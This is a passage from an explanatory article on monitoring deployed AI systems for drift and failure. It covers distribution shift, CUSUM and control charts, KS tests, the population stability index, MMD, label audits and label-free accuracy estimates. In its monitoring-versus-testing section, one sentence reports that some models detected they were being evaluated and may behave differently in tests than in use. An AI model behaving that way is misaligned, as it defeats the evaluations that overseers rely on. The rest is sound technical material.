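# Monitoring deployed AI systems for drift and failure

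## What monitoring a deployed AI system means

Monitoring a deployed AI system means measuring it while people are using it, to find out when it stops working as intended. The system might be a model that scores loan applications or a chatbot that answers a shop's customers. Its developers judged it good enough for release by testing it on past data, but it then runs for months or years while its users, its software and the world around it change. A model can get worse even if nobody changes it, usually without an error message. It keeps returning predictions in the right format and at the usual speed, but more of them are wrong.

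*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, March 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as NIST AI 800-4, defines monitoring broadly, as any type of measurement after a system has gone into at least partial operation. It sorts monitoring into six categories: functionality (whether the system still works as intended), operations (whether the service stays up), human factors (whether the outputs are clear and useful to people), security, compliance with rules, and large-scale impacts on society. Drift and failure belong mostly to functionality, though a security breach or an overloaded server can also make a system fail.

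A *monitor* is a procedure that observes a deployed AI system and signals when something may be wrong. Many monitors compare current data with *reference data*, which come from a period that the operators consider normal.

### Monitoring and testing

Testing happens at particular moments before release, under conditions the tester controls, while monitoring runs continuously on live data, within the live service's limits on computing and response time. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two in roughly this way. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, treats monitoring as an extension of testing into the period of use. That is a fair description of the purpose, but it leaves out that testers choose their cases and normally know the right answer to each, while monitoring has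 to work with whatever cases arrive, mostly without the answers.

Rao and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that better testing could remove the need for monitoring. A controlled test cannot reproduce the variety of real interactions. Many AI systems give different outputs for the same input, so a test only samples their behaviour. Some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in tests and in use. Larger and more realistic tests would help with all three problems, but they cannot cover changes that happen after testing.

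### The signals, and when they arrive

Inputs and outputs are the easiest signals to collect because the system already handles both. An operator who is allowed to store them has them immediately.

*Labels*, the true outcomes against which someone can check a prediction, are harder to obtain. A user who moves a message out of the junk folder gives a spam filter a label within hours. For a loan model, the label is whether the borrower repaid, which takes months or years to learn. If the bank turned the applicant down, there is no loan to repay and so no label. Rao and colleagues list the shortage of reliable labels among the main barriers to monitoring whether a system still works. When reliable labels are lacking, operators watch for changes in the inputs and predictions and treat these as hints about accuracy, as Naveed and colleagues describe.

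Even when labels arrive, an average over all of them can hide a failure. Leest and colleagues note that failures often occur in a small part of the input space. If a group makes up 5% of users and its error rate rises from 5% to 25%, the overall error rate rises by only one percentage point.

Logs are records that the software around the model keeps, such as when a data job last ran or which version of the model answered a request. They are available promptly, but in a large system they are spread across many machines, and they may contain personal information that the operator cannot freely use.

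User complaints can reveal errors that no metric covers, but they are a skewed sample. One participant in NIST's workshops expected people to ignore automatic feedback requests unless they were unhappy, and Rao and colleagues add that people may not know they can report a problem at all. People also can't complain about errors they can't see. For example, a customer who should have received a discount but didn't will rarely know it.

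### How the data can change

Write *X* for the inputs and *Y* for the true outcome. The probability of seeing a particular pair is then

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X),

where P(X) describes which inputs turn up, and P(Y|X) describes which outcomes go with a given input. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data a system's developers built or tested it on and the data it now meets. *Drift* is a shift, or a change in the system's behaviour, that develops over time. Either factor on the right-hand side can move.

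In a *covariate shift* the inputs change and the relation between inputs and outcomes does not:

P_old(X) ≠ P_new(X), while P_old(Y|X) = P_new(Y|X).

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that then has to work at night. What counts as a cyclist stays the same, but the images are darker.

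In a *concept shift* the relation itself changes:

P_old(Y|X) ≠ P_new(Y|X).

Here the example, from *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025), is a film recommender after Westerns have gone out of fashion. The viewer's profile and the film are the same as before, and the viewer is now less likely to enjoy it. (Names vary a good deal in this literature. Covariate shift also goes by "data drift" and "feature drift", concept shift by "concept drift", and some writers speak of concept shift only where P(X) stays fixed.)

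Whether a covariate shift does damage depends on which inputs become more common. Suppose the vision model errs on 2% of daytime images and 20% of night-time images. If 5% of its images are taken at night, its overall error rate is 2.9%. If that share rises to 40%, the error rate rises to 9.2%, even though the model's accuracy on each kind of image hasn't changed. If the night images disappear, the error rate falls to 2%. That is also a covariate shift, but it doesn't need an urgent alert. A *harmful shift* makes the system perform worse than a limit that people have agreed on beforehand.

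Concept shift is harder to detect. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes an extreme case in which a classifier sorts pictures into cats and dogs, and the meanings of the two words swap. The pictures stay the same, so P(X) does not change, but every answer that was correct is now wrong. Monitoring the inputs cannot reveal the shift, and neither can monitoring the outputs, because the model still gives the same answers for the same pictures. Real concept shifts are milder, and the inputs may change along with them, as when spammers start to write a new kind of message. How much an input monitor can detect therefore depends on how often the two kinds of change occur together, which has to be determined empirically.

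The symbols also leave out why the data changed, and the repair depends on the cause. Leest and colleagues distinguish natural drift, which comes from users, markets and other outside influences, from faults in the data pipeline, the software that collects and prepares the inputs. If a hospital's software update switches patients' weights from pounds to kilograms, every recorded weight falls by more than half. The inputs then show a large covariate shift, even though the patients haven't changed.

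A third possibility is that the model has changed. Many organisations rent their model from a vendor, and participants in NIST's workshops complained that it was hard to keep up with rapid vendor releases that add features to systems already in use. Such a release may change how the model turns inputs into predictions while the inputs and true outcomes stay the same. An output monitor might detect this change, but an input monitor will not.

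Sometimes the system causes the change in the world. The textbook chapter describes a hypothetical lender whose model links Oxford shoes to higher repayment rates than sneakers. Once the lender starts to approve people by their footwear, applicants catch on and all start wearing Oxfords, though they are no more creditworthy than before. A test before release could not have found this, because the relation between shoes and repayment held until the lender began to act on it.

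### One alert at an online shop

An invented case from Leest and colleagues shows how these distinctions matter to the person who gets the alarm. An online shop uses a model to predict which customers are about to leave, and offers them discounts or sends them messages to keep them. One of the model's inputs is the number of pages a customer visits. Visits by younger users suddenly drop in the logs, and a monitor on that input fires. The engineer on call has three explanations to choose from:

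- The shop is running a marketing campaign for older customers, which has skewed the traffic for a while. The model is fine, and the right response is to wait.
- A competitor is holding a flash sale, and younger customers really are behaving differently. The model's assumptions no longer hold, and it needs retraining on newer data.
- Someone changed the layout of a data table without telling anyone, and the model is receiving corrupt and out-of-date numbers. The engineer has to repair the feed, and retraining would only teach the model the corrupt numbers.

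The alert is the same in all three cases, and more statistics on the page-visit numbers would not reliably tell them apart. The information that distinguishes them is in the marketing calendar, news about competitors, the error logs of the data jobs, and the record of when each input was last refreshed. The consequences of a wrong guess also differ. Waiting out a broken feed, for example, means sending discounts to the wrong people for days.

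The second response is debatable because a flash sale may end within the week, and a model retrained on that week's behaviour may be out of date as soon as prices return to normal. Identifying the cause narrows the choice of response but does not always settle it.

### False alarms and delay

Every monitor needs a threshold for raising an alarm, and two quantities describe how well that threshold works. The *false alarm rate* is how often the monitor signals when nothing is wrong. The *detection delay* is the time, or the number of cases, between the start of a failure and the alarm. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms because random fluctuations cross it less often, but it also lengthens the detection delay because a real failure has to continue for longer before there is enough evidence of it.

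Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, illustrate this with a simulation. They draw random numbers with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and from the 500th number on they raise the mean to 0.1, a change too small to see by eye. Their monitor is the CUSUM procedure (short for "cumulative sum"). For each new number it computes how much more probable that number would be after the change than before it, takes the logarithm, and adds the result to a running total, which it never lets fall below zero:

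W_n = max(0, W_(n−1) + log[f₁(X_n) / f₀(X_n)]),

where f₀ and f₁ are the probability densities before and after the change. The total hovers near zero while all is normal and climbs afterwards. With a threshold of 2, the alarm came 60 observations after the change. A threshold of 1 would have caught the change sooner, but it would also have produced a false alarm at observation 112, when nothing had happened yet. Whether 60 observations is a long time depends on the system. At one a day it is two months, and at sixty a second it is one second.

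Much of this theory began in factory quality control, where the numbers are cleaner. The simplest control chart raises an alarm whenever a single measurement falls too far from the normal mean. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, works out the case for a limit of three standard deviations. The other two rows below follow from the same formula.

| Alarm beyond | Average measurements between false alarms | Average measurements to catch a shift of one standard deviation |
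|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 22 | 6 |
| 3 standard deviations | 370 | 44 |
| 3.5 standard deviations | 2,149 | 161 |

With one measurement a day, the middle row means about one false alarm a year and a delay of about six weeks. If a team keeps such a chart for each of 100 inputs that vary independently, it will get at least one false alarm on roughly one day in four.

The trade-off between false alarms and detection speed is strict only for a fixed method on fixed data. A CUSUM chart with the chapter's settings goes 465 measurements between false alarms and takes about 10 to catch the same shift, so it beats the three-standard-deviation chart on both counts. It adds up evidence from earlier measurements, which the simple chart ignores. But the simple chart is faster at catching big, sudden changes. It detects a shift of three standard deviations in 2.0 measurements on average,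 compared with 2.6 for the CUSUM chart. Choosing a method therefore involves guessing what kind of failure will occur.

There is also a floor that no method gets under. When false alarms are rare, the shortest achievable delay, in the worst case over when the change comes, is about

|log α| / D,

where α is the false alarm rate and D (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how different the data are after the change from what they were before. For normally distributed data with a standard deviation of 1, a shift of size δ in the mean gives D = δ²/2. Making false alarms ten times rarer therefore costs about 5 extra observations if the shift is one standard deviation, and about 460 if it is a tenth of one. Slow, slight drift is expensive to catch with confidence, and I would guess that many operators who ask for an "early warning" have not priced this in.

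Slow, slight drift is expensive to catch with confidence.

 It takes either a great many observations or a tolerance for false alarms.

Operators therefore have to decide which error they can better tolerate. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, describes the usual compromise, which is to limit false alarms and look for the procedure with the shortest average delay within that limit, or to limit the average delay and minimize false alarms.

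All these delays start when the data arrive. If labels take 90 days to arrive, a monitor that depends on them has an additional 90-day delay, however good its statistics are. A monitor on the inputs can start immediately, but what it measures may have little to do with errors.

### Four views of what to build

Much of the disagreement about monitoring is about what the shop should have had in place before the page-visit alert fired. One view is that it should watch the data, as it did, because inputs and outputs cost little to collect, are available immediately, and give the earliest warning when they change. A second view is that it should measure errors directly, paying for labels on at least a sample of cases, because the harm comes from wrong predictions.

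People who favour checking the conditions of use would have the shop write down the circumstances in which the model is supposed to work and test them against its logs. This relies on *context*, which Leest and colleagues define as information beyond a model's inputs, predictions and labels. They build a monitoring framework around it. The remaining view is that the shop should first make sure alarms reach a person with the duty and the power to act, because an alarm achieves nothing until then.

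A rich organisation could do all four, and the views conflict mainly over what to do first and what to trust. Several of the conflicts depend on evidence. Do changes in the data predict failures, or mostly cause false alarms? Do monitors keep working when conditions change? Should a monitor's baseline be updated over time, at the risk of treating a slow failure as normal? Do statistical methods developed for streams of numbers also work for language models and for agents, which take actions on a user's behalf? When an alarm reaches someone, does that person act on it?

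## The case for watching the data

Monitoring inputs and outputs requires no labels, so it can start the day a system goes live, whether that system scores loans or filters spam. When a data feed breaks, the wrong numbers appear in the inputs before the model uses them to make a prediction.

Cloudflare's own account of its outage on 18 November 2025 shows how this can happen (Cloudflare, 2025). The company routes and protects traffic for other firms' websites, and one of its models scores every request to help customers block bots. The model's features (its input variables) come from a file that a database query rebuilds every five minutes. That morning, engineers changed some database permissions, and the query began to return duplicate rows. The file grew from about 60 features to more than 200, exceeding the limit in the software that read it. On the newer version of that software, the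 model's module crashed and visitors saw error pages. The older version gave no error but assigned every request a bot score of zero, so customers who had set rules to block bots turned away real visitors too.

The crash was easy to notice, although the engineers first suspected an attack and took about three hours to stop the bad file from spreading. The scores that silently fell to zero are a better argument for data monitoring. Engineers could have caught the problem without knowing which visitors were really bots. A check for duplicate feature names could have rejected the file before it spread, and a chart of the scores would have shown the drop almost at once.

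The case is stronger still for models that retrain on recent data. Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Moving Fast With Broken Data*, describe a data validation system they built at Meta. In their hypothetical example, the sound fails in a new release of the Facebook app. The model that ranks the news feed receives corrupted audio features, and the next training run learns from them. When engineers repair the sound, the model gets worse again because it has adapted to the broken version. Testing the retrained model on held-out data may not catch this, since those data probably contain the same corruption. Engineers also often need longer to fix a bug than the model takes to retrain. Somebody therefore has to check the data before retraining.

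### Rules for values and schemas

The simplest data monitor is a list of rules. A schema gives the type of each feature and the values it may take, and software checks every new batch against it. TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, has a validation tool with dozens of such rules. One rule flags a whole-number feature that the schema declares to be true-or-false if its largest value is above 1. *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) argues for treating data as seriously as algorithms, because errors in the input can cancel out the gains from a better algorithm.

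When a rule fires, the alert usually identifies the faulty column, which makes the repair quick. But rules only catch values that somebody has declared impossible. In the hospital whose software switches from pounds to kilograms, a recorded weight of 80 is allowed before and after the switch, so most patients would pass any sensible range check. Shankar and colleagues call schema validation necessary but not sufficient, and report that most pipelines have some schema validation but still suffer many corruptions.

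Rules can also check whole batches of data. Meta's engineers originally set alerts for drops of more than 30% in completeness, the share of a feature's values that are not missing. So many of the alerts were false that the engineers silenced them. Some engineers got better results by tuning the threshold by hand, but this took months, and the best threshold varied between datasets.

### Comparing one feature at a time

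A two-sample test measures whether two batches of data could plausibly have come from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test does this for a single feature. For each batch, let F(x) be the share of values at or below x. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two curves:

D = max |F_now(x) − F_ref(x)|.

The monitor raises an alarm if D is larger than chance would normally produce. In the hospital, almost all adults' recorded weights were above 110 before the switch and below 110 afterwards, so D is close to its maximum of 1.

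For two batches of n values each, the usual limit for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at the 5% level is about 1.36 × √(2/n). That is 0.061 for 1,000 values and 0.0019 for a million. A large service will therefore get alarms for shifts of a fifth of a percentage point, which are real but seldom matter.

Shankar and colleagues found that the KS test produced many false alarms at Meta. They blame its reliance on D, the largest gap between the two curves, which a small share of outliers can create. In the standard test, however, outliers making up 1% of the records can't move D by more than 0.01, so sample size probably explains much of the problem, though their version differs in comparing 99 percentiles. They got better results from the Wasserstein-1 (earth mover's) distance, which measures the whole area between the curves, but computing significance by resampling was too slow for tables with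 up to hundreds of thousands of columns.

### The population stability index

Banks mostly use a different measure. The *population stability index* (PSI) sorts a feature, or the model's own score, into bins and compares the share of cases in each:

PSI = Σ (a − e) ln(a/e),

where a is a bin's current share and e its reference share. Suppose the reference shares are 50, 30 and 20%, and the current shares are 40, 30 and 30%. The three terms are

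- (0.40 − 0.50) × ln(0.40/0.50) = 0.022
- (0.30 − 0.30) × ln(0.30/0.30) = 0
- (0.30 − 0.20) × ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.041

and they add up to about 0.063. The customary warning line is 0.1, so the team takes no action.

The significance of an index of 0.063 depends on what the bins mean. If they are risk grades in which 1, 3 and 10% of borrowers default, the expected default rate has risen from 3.4 to 4.3%. If the grades run in the opposite order, the expected rate has fallen, but the index is the same. The index also misses any movement within a bin.

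Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace the warning line to an example in a 1994 text by Lewis, who also coined the index's name. In that example, a value below 0.10 calls for no action, a value between 0.10 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and a value above 0.25 means the bank may have to rebuild its model. Lewis did not tie these numbers to a particular size of shift or to the number of cases. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, similarly complains that people use the benchmarks without considering how often they give false alarms or miss real shifts.

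With few cases, PSI can signal drift when nothing has changed. If there is no drift and the reference shares are fixed, n × PSI approximately follows a chi-square distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom, where n is the number of current cases and B is the number of bins. PSI then averages about (B − 1)/n. With 10 bins, that is 0.18 for 50 cases, already in the warning zone, and 0.0009 for 10,000 cases. When Potgieter and colleagues simulated 50 cases in 10 bins with no shift, PSI reached 0.25 in 24% of runs.

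They also simulated a moderate shift, with a true index of 0.1. With 500 cases, the measured index almost never reached 0.25. They count this as a failure of the fixed threshold, which seems harsh, since an accurate measurement of 0.1 should be below 0.25. A better objection is that nobody derived the 0.25 threshold from the damage a shift does.

*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) explains that a statistical limit would fall as the sample grows and rise with the number of bins. In the three-bin example, the 5% limit is 5.99/n, which is 0.12 for 50 cases and 0.006 for 1,000. The same value of 0.063 is therefore unremarkable in a small branch but almost certainly reflects a real change in a large one.

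Burakov and Sudjianto (2026), in *The Hidden Statistics Behind Credit Risk*, suggest putting error bars on the index. They computed it weekly for the number of credit inquiries in a set of loan applications. The index spiked in April 2020, but lockdown had cut applications to as few as 82 in a week, so the error bars were very wide. From May onwards the index was lower but still elevated, with error bars that excluded zero, and they interpreted only this later period as real drift. This is a sensible way to sort alerts, but it is not a reliable test for drift, because the index can't go below zero and sampling noise pushes it above zero even when nothing has changed.

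Potgieter and colleagues would replace the index altogether. Their statistic, Σ (a − e)²/e, has limits based on the largest shift the bank will tolerate in any bin. This is useful because it separates shifts that matter from shifts that are merely detectable. However, the tolerance they recommend shrinks as the sample grows. With 50 borrowers in 5 equal bins, the amber warning corresponds to a shift of about 2 borrowers per bin, or 4 percentage points. With 10,000 borrowers in 20 bins, it corresponds to about 15 per bin, or 0.15 points, a shift few banks would care about. An operator who wants to flag only the shifts that matter has to choose the tolerance on business grounds.

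### Comparing many features at once

Suppose a faulty data job pairs each loan applicant's income with a different applicant's debts. Every column contains the same values as before, so the KS statistic and the PSI are zero for every feature, yet almost every record is wrong. A monitor has to compare whole records to catch this.

*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) does so with a similarity function, or kernel. A common choice is

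k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²),

which is 1 for identical records and approaches 0 for very different ones, with σ setting how quickly it falls. The squared discrepancy is

MMD² = (average k within the reference data) + (average k within the current data) − 2 × (average k between the two).

If both batches come from the same distribution, records are as similar across batches as within them, and the value is close to zero. To decide how large a value is suspicious, the operator pools the records, splits them at random into two groups, recomputes the value, and repeats this perhaps 100 times. The original value is significant at the 5% level if it is above 95% of the shuffled ones.

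The drawback is heavy computation. Two batches of 10,000 records contain about 200 million pairs, before any shuffling. An alarm also doesn't show which column is faulty, and a change in one feature can be missed when hundreds of others stay the same. Rabanser and colleagues' *Failing Loudly* (2019), an influential early comparison of such tests on image data, got good results with less computation by running KS tests on a trained classifier's outputs, which reduce thousands of pixels to a few numbers.

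### Judging single cases

All these tests need a batch of data. *Out-of-distribution detection* scores one input at a time, so the system can decline to answer or pass the case to a person. Naveed and colleagues list novel situations, corrupted data and deliberate attacks among the inputs it is meant to catch.

To build a basic detector, developers choose a score for unfamiliarity, such as the distance from an input to its nearest neighbours in the training data, or the model's lack of confidence in its top answer. They compute this score for normal data held out of training and set a threshold that 99% of those data stay under. In use, the detector flags every input that scores above the threshold.

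With 10,000 inputs a day, such a detector flags about 100 normal ones. If 10 inputs are truly unfamiliar and it catches them all, one flag in eleven is genuine. A batch test would probably miss those 10 cases entirely. The detector has the opposite weakness, because it can miss a shift made up of familiar cases. If a vision model's training data included night-time images, a rise in their share makes no single image strange. (Detectors can also be wrong about inputs that really are new, which is a question of whether monitors survive change themselves.)

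### Two hundred features, two false alarms a day

A team that tests 200 features every day at the 1% significance level will average 200 × 0.01 = 2 false alarms a day when nothing has changed, and people soon stop reading alerts like these.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Each feature is then tested at 0.01/200 = 0.00005, and the chance of any false alarm on a given day is at most 1%. The correction also makes each test less sensitive. For a test on a feature's mean, the team needs about 2.5 times as many records to have an even chance of catching the same shift.

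The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank i at which the p-value is no more than q × i/m, and flags all features up to that rank. On average, at most a share q of the flagged features are false alarms, if the tests are independent or positively related in a suitable way. The procedure suits broken feeds, which often damage many features at once, because each very small p-value loosens the limit for the rest.

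Corrections reduce chance alarms but not alarms caused by real, harmless changes. Shankar and colleagues had tens of thousands of features, many of them strongly correlated, so one holiday could set off many alerts. Their system, *gate*, summarizes each day's data with six statistics per feature, including completeness, the mean and the Wasserstein-1 distance from the previous day. It expresses each statistic as a number of standard deviations from its recent average, groups correlated features, and averages within each group. It then compares the day with the most similar earlier days and raises an alarm if even those are very different. A Sunday can therefore match earlier Sundays even if it differs from the Saturday before it. On data from Instagram, *gate*'s precision, the share of its alarms that were genuine, was on average 2.1 times that of the baseline method.

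### Control charts without labels

The control charts that factories use on measurements work equally well on a daily mean, a PSI or a KS distance, none of which needs labels. Shankar and colleagues describe a version in which the limits are the average of the past seven days plus or minus z standard deviations. The moving baseline follows slow trends, so it may also adjust to a slow failure and miss it. Seven days are also too few to estimate a standard deviation well. With limits of three standard deviations, independent and normally distributed daily values fall outside about 3% of the time, compared with 0.27% when the true mean and standard deviation are known. Over 200 features, that means six false alarms a day instead of one every two days.

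In *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025) present a method from American Express. They describe it as statistical process control, but in practice it is a paired t-test on distances. They split the training, reference and current data into n batches each. For every training batch, they measure the distance to a reference batch and to a current batch, using MMD or another measure, and subtract one from the other. If nothing has changed, the differences average zero. They measure both distances from the training data because some distance measures give positive values even for two samples from the same distribution.

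Small batches greatly reduce the computation this takes. With 100 batches of 100 records, MMD takes about one ten-thousandth of the computation that a permutation test with 100 shuffles needs on the same data. Tan and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with 100 normally distributed features, at a 5% significance level. The table shows the share of real changes that three of the monitors missed.

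| Change | KS with Bonferroni | Batched MMD | Batched Kullback–Leibler divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every mean rises from 0 to 0.04 | 0% | 1% | 91% |
| Every variance rises from 1 to 1.05 | 0% | 83% | 0% |
| Every correlation rises from 0 to 0.07 | 98% | 3% | 0% |

No method in the table does well on every kind of change, so an operator has to guess which kind will occur or run several monitors and correct for using several as well. The KS figures also make the test look better than it is, because Tan and colleagues gave every method the same computing budget, which allowed the KS test 87,900 records per window and the batched methods only 10,000. In another experiment, with 5,000 records per window, the KS test missed 88% of the same variance changes.

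Real traffic is harder to monitor than this simulated traffic. The t-test assumes that batches are independent, but records from the same hour or marketing campaign often are not. The method also tests each pair of windows separately, without carrying evidence over from earlier ones, so a team that ran it daily at the 5% level would get a false alarm about once every 20 days. A CUSUM chart of the daily distances would add up small differences over several days, which is closer to usual process control.

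## The case for measuring errors directly

A change in the inputs matters only if it makes the system wrong more often, and many changes don't. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) trained a model on records up to 2017 to predict which hospital patients would die within 14 days. They tested it on each half-year from 2018 to 2021. The death rate moved between 2.95% and 4.5% during this period, which included the first waves of COVID-19, but the model's performance hardly fell. Engineers alerted to the change in patients would have looked for a fault that didn't exist.

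A limit for errors is also easier to agree on than a limit for drift. A bank knows roughly what a bad loan costs, so it can decide that an error rate of 7% is too high, whereas the PSI's warning thresholds aren't based on any such cost. An error count also rises whatever the cause, whether that is a broken feed, a concept shift or a vendor's new release. However, somebody has to find out which predictions were wrong.

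### Putting errors on a control chart

When labels arrive by themselves, as they do for a spam filter, the team can plot the errors directly. To catch a rise in the error rate from 5% to 7%, the CUSUM procedure adds log(0.07/0.05) = 0.336 to a running total for each error and subtracts 0.021, the absolute value of log(0.93/0.95), for each correct prediction. The total tends to fall when the error rate is 5% and rise when it is 7%. If the team sets the threshold to give about one false alarm in 10,000 labels, the usual approximation puts the average delay at about 700 labels. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds roughly 600 labels to that delay.

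Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, build the agreed limit into the chart. Their example is a model that predicts which patients will make an unplanned return to hospital within 30 days. Its positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who do return. Suppose the hospital wants the PPV to stay above 60%. Each flagged patient who returns takes 0.4 off the chart's total, and each flagged patient who doesn't adds 0.6. The total climbs steadily only when the PPV is below 60%, so a drop from 70% to 65% doesn't make it do so, however much the inputs have changed.

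### How many labels an audit needs

For most systems somebody has to pay for labels. In a random audit, a person works out the right answer for a sample of recent cases, for instance by rereading a scan or checking a chatbot's reply. (A judge model, meaning a language model that grades another system's outputs, costs less, but its own mistakes then enter the count.)

The sample has to be random because complaints and cases the model was unsure about contain more errors than usual. An auditor can still check a larger share of the doubtful cases, as long as they weight each checked case by one divided by its chance of selection. If the auditor checks 10% of the doubtful cases and 1% of the rest, each doubtful case counts 10 times and each other case counts 100 times.

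If an audit of n cases finds an error rate p, the usual 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

Suppose the error rate was 5% at release and an audit now finds 7%.

| Labels in the audit | 95% interval around 7% |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0% to 12.0% |
| 300 | 4.1% to 9.9% |
| 625 | 5.0% to 9.0% |
| 1,200 | 5.6% to 8.4% |

An audit therefore needs at least about 625 labels to distinguish the two rates. With that many, it would still miss the rise about half the time, because a system with a true error rate of 7% will show a lower rate in about half of samples. To catch the rise four times in five, the audit needs about 1,200 labels. If the 5% figure is itself an estimate from an earlier audit, each of the two audits needs about 2,200.

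A radiologist who takes five minutes per scan would need 100 hours to label 1,200 scans. But in a service that makes a million predictions a month, a rise of two percentage points in the error rate means 20,000 extra errors a month. The number of labels needed does not grow with traffic, so audits are less of a burden for big services than for small ones.

A team can collect labels gradually. If it checks 50 random cases a day and feeds the results into the CUSUM chart above, it would get a false alarm about every 200 days and catch the rise after about two weeks on average. Computing a fresh confidence interval every day would produce many more false alarms, because each interval is another chance for one. Newer sequential tests based on betting also allow daily checks.

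An audit can't supply an answer that nobody has yet. A radiologist can reread a scan today, but no reviewer can tell a bank whether a borrower will repay next year.

### Errors within subgroups

An audit can also miss a failure in a small group unless the team breaks down its results by group. In the earlier example, where the error rate rises to 25% for 5% of users, even 2,000 labels may not reveal the change in the overall rate. But an audit of 1,200 cases includes about 60 from this group, which is enough to detect the increase because the interval around 25% runs from 14% to 36%.

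To detect a smaller rise within the group, from 5% to 7%, the team needs 1,200 labels from that group alone, or 24,000 from a random sample of all users, so it would have to sample the group more heavily. With 20 groups to watch, a Bonferroni correction nearly doubles the number of labels needed for each. Feng and colleagues add that the team needs extra data before release to set a limit for each group, and that the chart loses power if the failure affects a group that nobody listed. This kind of monitor is most useful when the team already suspects which groups a failure would harm.

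### Two worlds with the same inputs

Since labels are slow or expensive, operators would like to infer the error rate from the inputs alone. The swapped cats and dogs were one case in which this fails, and a short argument shows how general the limit is. Imagine two worlds, A and B, in which the same inputs turn up equally often but P(Y|X) differs. The model is wrong 5% of the time in A and 40% of the time in B. Everything an input-only monitor can use, including the model's predictions, its confidence and the distance from the reference data, follows from the inputs and so has the same distribution in both worlds. Hence

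P(alarm in A) = P(alarm in B).

Every alarm is false in A and correct in B, so a monitor with a 5% false alarm rate in A will detect the failure in B only 5% of the time. Collecting more data or using a better statistic won't help.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove a formal version of this. They consider an operator who knows the old distribution P_old(X, Y) and the new input distribution P_new(X) exactly. This operator can work out the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier if and only if a further assumption leaves only one possible P_new(Y|X). Someone who knew P_new(Y|X) could also write down the best possible predictor, so estimating accuracy is in general as hard as finding that predictor.

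A corollary is that no single method works for every kind of shift. Garg and colleagues illustrate it with overlapping normal distributions, but an invented clinic makes the same point with easier numbers. Of its patients, 10% are ill. Scans look suspicious for 90% of the ill and 10% of the healthy, and a model calls every suspicious scan an illness, so it is wrong 10% of the time. Then the share of suspicious scans rises from 18% to 34%. At least two explanations fit:

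- More patients have suspicious scans, and such a scan means illness exactly as often as before, namely half the time. This is a covariate shift, and the error rate rises to 17.8%.
- More patients are ill (30% instead of 10%), and ill and healthy patients produce the same kinds of scan as before. This is a *label shift*, in which P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) does not, and the error rate stays at 10%.

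The scans are identical under both explanations. A few hundred labelled scans would settle the matter, but no number of unlabelled ones will.

The argument covers only the worst case. It doesn't establish how likely it is to end up in world B with no trace of the change in the inputs, and an operator with good reason to rule out such a change can still learn a lot without labels.

### Estimating the error rate without labels

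*Importance weighting* relies on the assumption of covariate shift. The team takes its old labelled cases, weights each by how much more common that kind of input has become,

w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x),

and computes the weighted error rate. For the vision model whose share of night-time images rose from 5% to 40%, each old night image gets a weight of 8 and each day image a weight of 0.63. The estimate is 9.2%, which is correct.

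The weighted estimate is correct because P(Y|X) stayed the same and the old test set contained some night images, without which the team would have nothing to weight. The estimate is imprecise if there are few of them. If the old test set had 1,000 images, only 50 were taken at night, and the 95% interval around 9.2% runs from about 5% to 14%. A similar method works for label shift, using weights P_new(y)/P_old(y), if P(X|Y) stays the same.

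Other estimates come from the model's confidence. The simplest method averages this confidence, so a mean of 93% implies an error rate of 7%. This works only if the model's confidence matches its accuracy on the new data, but networks are often overconfident on unfamiliar inputs.

Garg and colleagues propose a fix called *average thresholded confidence*. If the model is wrong on 8% of its labelled validation cases, the team finds the confidence level that 8% of those cases fall below. If 15% of next month's cases fall below the same level, the estimated error rate is 15%. The model's confidence scores no longer have to be accurate in general, but the share of cases below that level has to keep matching the share of errors.

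Another approach is to train two models on the same data with different random starting points, and to estimate the error rate as the share of new inputs on which they disagree. This fails when both models make the same mistake. It also doubles the compute needed for training.

The table shows how many percentage points, on average, these estimates were from the true accuracy in Garg and colleagues' experiments. They first rescaled each model's confidence to fit held-out data.

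| New data | Importance weighting | Average confidence | Disagreement of two models | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 2.3 | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| ImageNet photographs, natural shifts | 6.5 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Animals, same subtypes as in training | 11.1 | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Animals, new subtypes | 27.0 | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |

Thresholded confidence is the most accurate method in every row, and in the first two it is about as accurate as a decent audit without needing any labels. But in the last row, where the classes are familiar and the subtypes within them are new, it is off by 11 points. An operator who needs to tell 5% from 7% can't rely on such an estimate, and can't tell which row applies without labels. These methods are useful for detecting large drops in accuracy, after which the operator should get labels.

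### D3M, a monitor for harmful shifts only

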